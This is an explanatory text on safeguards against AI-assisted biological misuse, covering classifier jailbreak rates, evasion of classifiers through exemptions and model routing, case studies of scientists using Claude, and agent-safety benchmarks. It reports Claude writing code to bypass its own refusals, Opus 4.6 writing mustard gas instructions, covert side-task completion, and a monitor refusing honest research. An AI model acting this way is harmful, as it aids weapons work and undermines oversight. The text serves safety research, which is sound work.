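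Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for these classifiers that had become public since May 2025. It had expected one to be available on up to 10–20% of days. This is encouraging, but Anthropic counted a jailbreak as public only if a person could find it with an ordinary internet search. Specialists it paid to search hidden parts of the web also found none, though Anthropic acknowledged that they might not have had access to the right places.

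Bounty participants and outside testers privately found jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. It also wrote that many widely known jailbreaks could still defeat the trained refusals of most models without such classifiers. So in early 2026, Anthropic was not relying on refusal training to keep a determined user from getting help with a biological weapon.

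Anthropic's case for safety, like OpenAI's, assumes that a non-expert would need repeated help. Anthropic expects this to take dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works briefly or makes the model less accurate would be of limited use. Anthropic admits it can't be confident of this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

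Different developers' results are also hard to compare. Testers count different things, such as hours, successful attacks or questions answered, and Anthropic points out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

### Ways around a classifier

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if they can use an account without classifiers. Anthropic exempts some users who have a legitimate need. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. A separate product for people with US security clearances also did not require the classifiers. Anthropic considered it unlikely, but not implausible, that someone dangerous would obtain an exemption or steal an exempt user's credentials.

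Anthropic's safeguards already had a larger gap when it wrote this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's next risk report, from August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access through outside companies, many of which did not screen workers well enough to exclude someone dangerous. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the records reviewers would have used to notice a problem.

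Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from authorised red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have been dual-use. The search depended on the model recognising harmful content, so it can't completely rule out misuse.

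In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low". The Next Web reports that in August the company raised the rating to "low" and said it now thought other gaps of this kind were more likely to exist. Thousands of hours of attacks on the classifiers could not have revealed the problem, because the testers attacked a system with the classifiers switched on.

### Novices and experts

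Most people who might misuse a model are not professional red-teamers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87).

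In the trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work, whereas the institute found that an expert needed seven hours to break a model's biological safeguards. These findings may be compatible because the expert was asking for things that the developer had decided to block. The novices in the trial were doing tasks that stand in for dangerous work, and much of what they needed may have been ordinary biology that developers deliberately allow.

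Participants also used several models, which may have had safeguards of different strengths. Self-reported difficulty can also be misleading, because a novice who gets a general answer may not realise that the model has left something out. The result is therefore weak evidence about jailbreaks, but better evidence that beginners with no special skill in attacking models can still get a lot of useful dual-use help despite safeguards.

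The novices did not get the full benefit of the models, since the models often scored higher on their own. It is less clear whether such help carries over to a laboratory. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial of basic laboratory procedures with eight people and found no benefit from Claude, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

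### A thousand tries

If each try against a safeguard has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 3,000 tries have about a 95% chance. Stronger safeguards increase the number of tries needed to reach the same chance of success. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system. If that were the true rate, 1,000 tries would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one.

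Real attempts are not independent. An idea that has already failed will often fail again when reworded, so persistence is less effective than the formula implies. But attackers also learn. In Anthropic's public test, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two.

Account bans can cut this short. If each failed try has a probability d of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding first is:

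$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With p at 0.1% and d at 1%, one account gives an attacker about a 9% chance of success and lasts about 90 tries on average. Ten accounts raise the chance to about 61%, almost the same as 1,000 tries with no risk of a ban. If d is 10%, one account gives about a 1% chance and ten accounts about 9%. Bans therefore help most when the developer notices attacks quickly and makes it hard for the same person to return.

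The tests described here mostly leave out account bans. The UK AI Security Institute ran its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a filter that judges each exchange separately can't detect repeated attempts.

But counting flags is not enough to tell attackers from legitimate experts. Suppose each request from a typical honest user has a 0.05% chance of setting off the classifier. Over 1,000 requests, that user has about a 1.4% chance of being flagged three or more times. A virologist whose requests set it off 5% of the time would be flagged about 50 times and could look much like an attacker. Someone has to examine the requests themselves to tell the two apart. Anthropic had planned to search past conversations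 for jailbreaks in use, but by February 2026 it had made this work a lower priority because the results had not been useful enough to act on.

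## Scientists who used Claude for dual-use biology, 2025–2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. Investigators who read real conversations often have to guess what the user wants, whereas red-teamers know what they want from a model and can check whether they got it.

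The scientists used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. They bypassed rules that bar access from certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries. It says it is not claiming the scientists intended harm, and that naming them could put them at risk.

### A blocked application and a detour

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the applicants wanted to study changes that could help the virus spread and escape the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

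The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so Claude gave no help with it. Anthropic still investigated because the combination of subject and institute was worrying. The investigation led to a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The platform's developers treated blocked requests as a problem for their customers and had built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

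Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began sending biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developer described it as a way to reduce over-refusal. The chikungunya research also progressed, and Claude helped edit documents about it that emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost rather than those it had gained. Anthropic infers from the documents that the project had gone beyond a proposal. In September, Anthropic was still banning connected accounts as it found them.

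The classifier blocked the request it was designed to block, but Claude still helped the same people in other ways. A biology filter would not be expected to block code that chooses between AI models, because the code contains no biology and over-refusal is a common and often justified complaint. Claude's help with the editing is harder to explain. Describing the changes as losses may have made the work sound safer, much as covert wording hid dishonest aims in SciIntBench, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this is why Claude helped.

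It is also unclear how much the block hindered the group. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which other model was involved or whether it answered. The block may have held the work back if that model was much weaker than Claude, but it made almost no difference if the model was as good. In either case, Anthropic can't see requests sent to another company, and it had first learned of this research through a blocked request.

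### Thousands of messages to weaker models

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Understanding how that could change might help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it might also help someone create one, and the experiments could cause a laboratory accident.

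The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Claude helped design studies, analyse data, decide which experiments mattered most and edit the write-up. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which Anthropic counts among its weakest models. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models, which block high-risk work of this kind, kept the researcher on the weaker ones. It eventually banned the account.

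Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. This is plausible, because neither model can do expert-level biology research. But designing a study is more than clerical work, and nobody has compared the researcher's results with what they would have achieved alone.

Anthropic also doesn't describe the researcher trying to use a stronger model. The researcher might have tried one and been blocked, heard about the blocks from colleagues, or preferred a cheaper model. If price was the reason, the case provides little evidence about the classifiers.

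The project was at an early stage, but the researcher's data labels suggested that the group had physical samples of the virus. The group probably had the samples, equipment and practical skill that a novice would lack even with good instructions, so even modest help could have sped up real experiments.

### A full application in about an hour

Another user got much more help from a stronger model, Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The application, written for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities, proposed work with live viruses.

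The research aimed to explain how these viruses disable immune defences and to show that removing this ability weakens them. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it. The classifier allowed the request because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus.

The chikungunya application also concerned how a virus escapes immune defences, but the proposed work would strengthen the virus. Treating the two applications differently is reasonable if the text is the only evidence available. It also gives applicants a reason to describe their research as weakening a virus, whatever they plan to do with the results.

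The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. Account monitoring works best when an account's history covers one person's project. Here, the combined activity of several harmless customers could have looked suspicious, or a worrying customer could have gone unnoticed among the rest. Anthropic doesn't report a separate outcome for this case, but says it banned the users' accounts in all five cases.

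Opus 5 also receives the dual-use biology requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks, though it is the less capable model. The orthopoxvirus application shows that it can still help a trained scientist a lot. Opus 5 probably only saved time, since someone qualified to run such experiments could have written the application without Claude. A funder would still have to approve the project, and the laboratory work would take far longer than an hour.

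### Two toxin projects

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components from many kinds of animal, and then software that designed improved versions. The stated goal was to find new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. This is realistic, since the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. But the catalogue also included starting points for paralysing molecules, derived from toxins that are export-controlled because they could be used as incapacitating weapons. The project was part of a state-supported programme, and the researcher cited articles on the dual-use nature of such work.

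The other researcher used Claude to redesign a range of toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the bacterial toxin and the viral protein vague.

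Claude helped with both projects largely unimpeded, and Anthropic says this was by design. Anthropic's classifier is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These two users were professionals working on new molecules that might become medicines or poisons. A classifier broad enough to stop them would also block much ordinary drug research, as Fable 5's did at launch.

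Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for breaking its location rules. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken those rules, and the classifier would have allowed the work there too.

### Why the messages weren't enough

In four of the five cases, neither Claude's training nor Anthropic's classifiers stopped Claude from helping substantially with the research, and Anthropic doesn't mention a jailbreak in any of them. The users mostly asked for things biologists ordinarily need. Anthropic doesn't separate the models' own refusals from blocks by the classifiers, so it's impossible to tell from these cases how well either safeguard would have worked alone.

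Both safeguards act on text, so they can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who sends the same message. A contractor or reward model comparing two drafts of a grant application has no information about the institute's other work. Safe-completion training doesn't solve this either, because a sound plan for weakening a virus isn't clearly dangerous in itself.

Information about the user can help where the text can't. The usual rule for updating on evidence shows how much:

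$$\frac{P(W \mid x, c)}{P(L \mid x, c)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(x \mid W)}{P(x \mid L)} \times \frac{P(c \mid W, x)}{P(c \mid L, x)}$$

W means that the research serves a weapons programme, L means that it has a legitimate purpose, x is the message and c is the context, such as where the user works. As a made-up example, suppose one in 1,000 requests for help with a certain kind of virology serves a weapons programme. If both kinds of researcher would write the same message, the fraction containing x alone equals 1, and the message doesn't change the odds. Now suppose that half of the weapons researchers work at military institutes, compared with 5% of the others. Learning that a user works at one multiplies the odds by ten, raising the chance of a weapons programme from 0.1% to about 1%. That may justify an investigation, but about 99 in 100 such users would still be doing legitimate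 work.

Concealment is weaker evidence of weapons work than it seems. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that a wish for secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but that scientists may also just want the best tools for their research and careers. In a country where Claude is unavailable, every scientist who uses it has to get round the block, so doing so doesn't help distinguish weapons researchers from legitimate ones. An anonymous expert also told Gounder that the cases fit legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their colleagues in the United States and Europe. The instruction to keep the toxin descriptions vague is harder to explain this way, although scientists also have ordinary reasons to protect unpublished work.

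Scientists may not know what their own research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a chatbot had asked one of them about the purpose of an experiment, the researcher could have given an honest but wrong answer.

### How much the cases prove

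Anthropic concludes from the cases that significant dual-use research has links to "state actors of concern" and that the people doing it routinely evade Anthropic's controls to use Claude. It doesn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but an unspecified number had notable dual-use potential.

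*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, quotes two experts who read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said they were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. She warned that seemingly legitimate research could let them "hide in plain sight".

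Weber and Monarez both go further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Koblentz thinks it is impossible to tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He notes that the pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

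Koblentz's interpretation fits the published evidence best. Weber's concern rests partly on his view that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. If he is right, that is a good reason to worry about who uses these models, but it doesn't show what these scientists were doing.

Koblentz would judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic withheld the names. It had a good reason, since the scientists may be innocent, but everyone else has to depend on one company's summary. Weber and Monarez read the report in advance, which isn't the same as checking the conversations behind it. The cases can't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose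 the most notable ones it had found.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusions, because evidence that biology needs vetted access supports a product it launched the same month. Eight days after the report came out, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) described the company's move into laboratory biology. Anthropic could therefore end up deciding which rival drug developers may use its best model.

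Some of Anthropic's disclosures are unflattering. Claude wrote code that helped a platform avoid Claude's own refusals, Opus 5 drafted a full application for a hidden customer, and a banned operator returned within days. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these details out, so they make the basic facts more believable. But they don't show how worrying the research was or how much the classifiers achieved.

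### Checking the scientist as well as the request

Anthropic wants to combine filters on the most dangerous material with trusted access for legitimate scientists. It argues that developers need information about accounts and institutions to verify users, and stored conversations to detect misuse. It now considers trusted access the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

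OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for using the company's general models, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers a separate family of specialised models.

| | Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI's general models | Specialised biology models |
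| Who can get it | US organisations at launch | Vetted organisations | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| Main condition | Verification as a life sciences professional | Verified identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission | Review of the organisation and its intended use |

Anthropic developed its programme with the US government and loosens only some safeguards for members. OpenAI goes further with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, and relies on trusted access as the primary safeguard. Because post-training here removes refusals instead of adding them, security depends much more on who gets an account. The model would refuse fewer requests from someone who stole an approved account or misused their own.

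OpenAI tries to limit this risk through its customers. For its general models, it asks organisations to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against staff misuse, and a named person who oversees access. These organisations must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. GPT-Rosalind customers may not offer the model to outsiders, which rules out the kind of resale that hid the orthopoxvirus researcher. GPT-Rosalind has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review.

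Checking institutions is more practical than judging the purpose of every message, because a company can examine a few thousand institutions in some depth but can't investigate the background to millions of questions. But these checks depend on approved institutions being honest and competent enough to supervise their own staff. Biopreparat, for example, could probably have easily produced credentials for its scientists.

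Monitoring raises a similar problem because companies want to keep their research private. Anthropic is introducing a system in which business customers store their conversations on their own infrastructure and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect and respond to misuse. A pharmaceutical company could protect its trade secrets this way, but a customer with something to hide couldn't be relied on to review its own conversations.

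Trusted access would also have made little difference to the five cases, because none of the scientists used Anthropic's most capable models. In August, Anthropic said that biology and chemistry researchers could still use Opus models, and an Opus model wrote the orthopoxvirus application. Vetting can keep unapproved users from getting stronger help, but it doesn't remove the help that ordinary models already give. To stop work like the toxin projects, Anthropic would have to restrict those models further, which would send more legitimate biologists, along with the suspicious ones, to other companies or to models that copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

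### Who decides which scientists are legitimate

Weber told Volz that only trusted researchers should have access to AI models with this level of biological ability, and that the United States must deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. A rule based on countries shuts out many people who pose no danger. By Anthropic's account, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found at adversarial state institutions were ordinary civilian science.

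Restricting access by country can also shut out scientists in friendly countries. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations at launch, so for now the researcher who answered Nigeria's call for a Lassa fever vaccine has no more access than a weapons scientist would. Anthropic is working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad.

OpenAI also started with US companies. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI made the models available to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September 2026, the day after Anthropic published its cases. US university laboratories have their own application route, and OpenAI offers access to the US government and allied partners for public health and biodefence. A small laboratory in a poor country may find it much harder than a large drug company does to document its governance and security,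 even if its research is just as valuable.

The companies largely make these decisions themselves. OpenAI's terms for its general models let it suspend an organisation's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes an earlier scheme, acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. A scientist turned down by OpenAI can try another company, but may get a weaker model.

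Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya request or to publish what it found. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for doing both but called it bad news that the efforts were voluntary. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quote him as saying that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for severe national security risks.

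A government could contribute intelligence about foreign institutions that no company has. It could also set common standards, so that a request one developer refuses doesn't go to another. But a government has its own interests, and may favour its own country's scientists and trust its own military laboratories to do research that it would treat as a warning sign anywhere else.

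## Agents given harmful multi-step tasks

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or the controls of a laboratory robot. A scientist can now give an agent a whole task instead of asking a model for one answer at a time. The agent picks a tool, reads the result and continues until it has finished.

Harm may then be visible only in the task as a whole. Suppose the student with the failed experiment has an agent try ten ways of excluding data, one instruction at a time, and then asks it to write up the one that gave a significant result. Excluding outliers and writing a methods section are ordinary work, but leaving out the other nine analyses is dishonest. If there is no real effect and each analysis has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 40%.

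### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) was an early test of how readily agents carry out openly malicious tasks. It has 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and four versions of each task that differ in detail and hints. Each task needs between two and eight tools, usually in a set order. In one task, the agent must find a passport forger and email them an order. The tools are simulated, so no email is actually sent.

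Every harmful task has a harmless version, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. The harmless versions measure how well a model does this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed correctly. Fixed rules do most of the scoring, for example by checking whether an email went to the right address, and a language model judges only narrow questions. An agent that agrees to help but does the task badly therefore scores low. The researchers tested 15 models, first with plain requests and then with a slightly adapted chatbot jailbreak. The table gives results for six of them.

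| Model | Refused, plain request | Refused, jailbreak | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 90.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 80.5% |

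Mistral Large 2 refused only about one in 100 of these tasks without any jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on most of the other models but not on Llama 3.1 405B or Claude 3 Haiku. Llama's harm score was low partly because it performed poorly on this kind of task, since it scored only 38.6% on the harmless tasks.

The jailbreak did not make agents noticeably less competent. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with a jailbroken request, it scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on harmless tasks. Jailbreaks have made Claude much less accurate on difficult science questions, but the AgentHarm tasks are fairly easy, so a model could lose some ability and still complete them.

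Some providers let a developer force a model to call a tool. Forcing a tool call alone cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 83.7% to 63.3%. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, because a forced tool call replaces the words that would normally begin a refusal.

### From conversation to action

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful agent tasks as often as harmful chat requests. They rewrote some of the tasks as similar requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, respectively.

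Claude's gap is less certain than GPT-4o's. The researchers describe the comparison as covering 76 tasks, but every rate they give is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests 44 requests of each kind. If so, Claude's gap comes from three requests and GPT-4o's from ten. The jailbreak widened the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 72.7% of jailbroken chat requests and 29.5% of jailbroken agent tasks. Claude 3 Haiku instead refused more often as an agent than in chat.

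The researchers suggest that developers had focused refusal training on chat. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to situations its safety training does not cover.

An agent's chances of refusing at each step of a task are not independent. Lyu and colleagues found that models tend to continue what they have started, and an agent halfway through a task has a long record of its own cooperation in its context. Longer tasks may therefore offer less protection than they would if the steps were independent. In that case, a model with a 10% chance of stopping at each of eight steps would finish only 43% of the time.

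Some agents refused after using several tools. A late refusal is more useful from an agent than from a chatbot, because the chatbot may already have given the dangerous information. An agent that stops before sending the email still prevents the order, though it can't take back an email it has sent.

AgentHarm has no category for research misconduct or dual-use science, and its users state their bad intentions openly in a single message. SciIntBench found that chatbots refuse much less often when users hide a dishonest aim, so AgentHarm's refusal rates probably overstate how often an agent would refuse a student who never admits to cheating.

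### Claude at the computer

The models tested in AgentHarm are now obsolete, but Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 refused all but one of 150 malicious coding requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, it refused 83.2% of attempts at a different set of malicious tasks. Added instructions and a reminder to consider whether a file was malicious raised this to 99.6%. The same changes also raised its success rate on harmless and dual-use tasks from 91.8% to 95.6%.

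Opus 4.6 did worse when it had tools for operating a computer. It refused about 88% of harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and complied with roughly 26 of 224 attempts. Opus 4.5 had almost exactly the same refusal rate.

Anthropic also ran a small pilot in which an auditor model tried to get another model to misbehave on an isolated computer. The model under test worked through a graphical interface and had ordinary programs such as a word processor and a spreadsheet. The auditor could add files to make the situation more convincing.

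Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for producing mustard gas. In another case, it worked on the accounts of a group that the auditor had strongly implied was a gang committing heinous crimes. In the pilot, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, and it got similar results from Opus 4.5. Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective in graphical settings.

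These two examples from the pilot show that such failures happen, but Anthropic doesn't report how often. Its summary says both models knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Detailed instructions sound like more than a small contribution, although mustard gas is more than a century old and instructions alone don't provide the materials or skill to make it.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* brought the finding to a wider audience after Anthropic repeated it in a report on sabotage. The report mainly covered harmful actions that models might take on their own, a risk Anthropic considered low but not negligible. The pilot is evidence about a different problem, that of models complying with harmful requests.

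Later results are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. It then found that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results don't show whether a newer model would still fill in the spreadsheet.

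### Safeguards for AI systems that do science

Some agents are meant to carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a system on GPT-4o and added a safeguard at each of four steps. They also wrote 240 risky research tasks in six fields and 120 tasks involving 30 simulated laboratory tools.

| Step | Safeguard | Measured effect |
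|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Monitor that can reject it | Rejected 86.7% of risky tasks, against 65.0% for GPT-4o alone |
| Discussion between agents | Agent that raises ethical and safety concerns | Small and uneven early on, large when the agents settle on a final idea |
| Use of laboratory tools | Monitor that knows each tool's safety rules | Safe tool use rose from 5.8% to 47.5% with a malicious instructor, and from 43.3% to 50.0% with a benign one |
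| The finished paper | Ethics reviewer | Ethics scores rose by 44.4% on average |

The request monitor also rejected more disguised requests, averaging 77.6% across seven types of attack, compared with 25.1% for GPT-4o. But it probably rejected a lot of honest research too. In half of the 240 tasks, the user has no harmful intent and the danger comes from accidents or from the work itself. The monitor rejected 208 tasks in their original wording, so even if it caught all 120 malicious ones, it also rejected at least 88 of the other 120. Some of those may have needed a safety warning rather than a refusal, which can halt a legitimate project.

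Zhu and colleagues report a 35% improvement in safety over other AI research systems. This matches a test on 20 biology tasks where, without the request monitor, the average safety score rose from 2.45 to 3.30 out of 5. Adding the monitor raised the score to 4.83, but the monitor rejected 18 of the 20 tasks, and the researchers gave every rejected task a 5. The two papers it allowed must therefore have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the monitor, so all of the extra improvement came from refusing to do the research.

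In the discussion tests, a malicious agent that joined at the end lowered the safety score to 0.5 in every field, and a defending agent kept it between 3.66 and 4.22. These figures need checking, because the caption to the published scores calls each value "a placeholder".

The tool tests are the most worrying because half of the tool calls broke the safety rules, even with a benign instructor and a monitor. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o, but these tools were simulated. A real reactor at the wrong temperature could injure someone before an ethics reviewer saw the paper.

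Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a similar set of layers. One continually attacks the system to find weaknesses, another uses a safety agent to check messages between the other agents, and a third controls what enters and leaves. The design is conceptual, so no one has measured its effect yet. It does cover threats that don't require a malicious user, such as false papers planted where an agent will retrieve them, or a stream of faulty commands that jams laboratory robots. The review found almost no tests of how scientific agents handle attacks that overload equipment or corrupt training data.

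### When model judges disagree

Most of these safeguards use one model to judge another's work. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, found that such judgements depend heavily on which model makes them. GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each turned 51 published papers on language technology into harmful research proposals, but only after the researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards. The original papers were legitimate, and some described tools for detecting bias.

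Each model then scored all the proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. GPT-4.1's average scores for the three sets of proposals were between 4.39 and 4.48, Grok-3's between 3.96 and 4.09, and Gemini's between 3.54 and 3.79. The models' scores agreed most on harmfulness. GPT-4.1 did not detect that one proposal never named its dataset, but Grok-3 and Gemini did.

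The differences between judges would strongly affect what a monitor with a fixed threshold blocks. GPT-4.1 gave every one of Grok-3's proposals an overall score of at least 4, while Gemini gave at least half of the same proposals 3.33 or less. A system that blocked anything scoring 4 or more would stop all of them with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at most half with Gemini.

It's unclear which judge was right, because no human experts scored the proposals and nobody carried them out. The study shows that models can write harmful plans that other models rate as plausible, but not that the plans would work. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that people still need to assess such risks.

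AgentHarm suggests that asking model judges narrower questions is a partial solution. A judge may not reliably rate how harmful the student's project is on a scale of 1 to 5, but it could check whether the paper mentions all ten analyses in the agent's log.

### Training on whole tasks

If refusals learned in conversation don't fully carry over to action, an obvious remedy is to train on complete tasks. A developer could extend the reward from safe-completion training to the whole sequence:

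$$R(\tau) = h(\tau) \cdot s(\tau)$$

Here τ is everything from the user's first instruction to the agent's last action, h is how helpful the work was, and s is how safe it was. In the student's project, each step might score 1 for safety on its own, but the whole sequence could score 0 because the paper conceals nine analyses.

This makes learning harder, since a single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. It also depends on a grader that can follow a long task, and the disagreement between model judges suggests that graders may not be reliable enough yet.

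The best evidence for training on whole tasks is OpenAI's training against GPT-Red, which rewarded models for finishing their tasks as well as for resisting attacks. It worked well against prompt injection but not against biology jailbreaks, so training on whole tasks may protect only against the kinds of harm it includes. AgentHarm found a gap between how models behave in chat and how they behave as agents, which shows why such training might be needed, but it didn't test whether the training would close that gap.

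Instructions are a simpler option. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told agents to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate under the jailbreak rose from 13.6% to 89.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose to only 67.0%, and Mistral Large 2 still refused nothing.

### Monitoring across sessions

Monitoring across sessions suits agents because they leave a detailed record of files, commands and results. If the student runs the ten analyses on Monday and asks for the paper on Friday, a monitor that checks only Friday's session will find nothing wrong.

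The evidence for this kind of monitoring is mostly indirect. OpenAI's results with it for GPT-6 Astra concern self-harm and violence, not research. SafeScientist's monitors improved safety within a single project but did not track users across projects.

Agents may also get better at avoiding notice. Anthropic found that when researchers explicitly told Opus 4.6 to complete suspicious side tasks during normal work without attracting attention, it did so significantly better than earlier models. A malicious user could give the same instruction. Monitors that worked well on earlier agents therefore need retesting on each new model.

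### Human approval of physical steps

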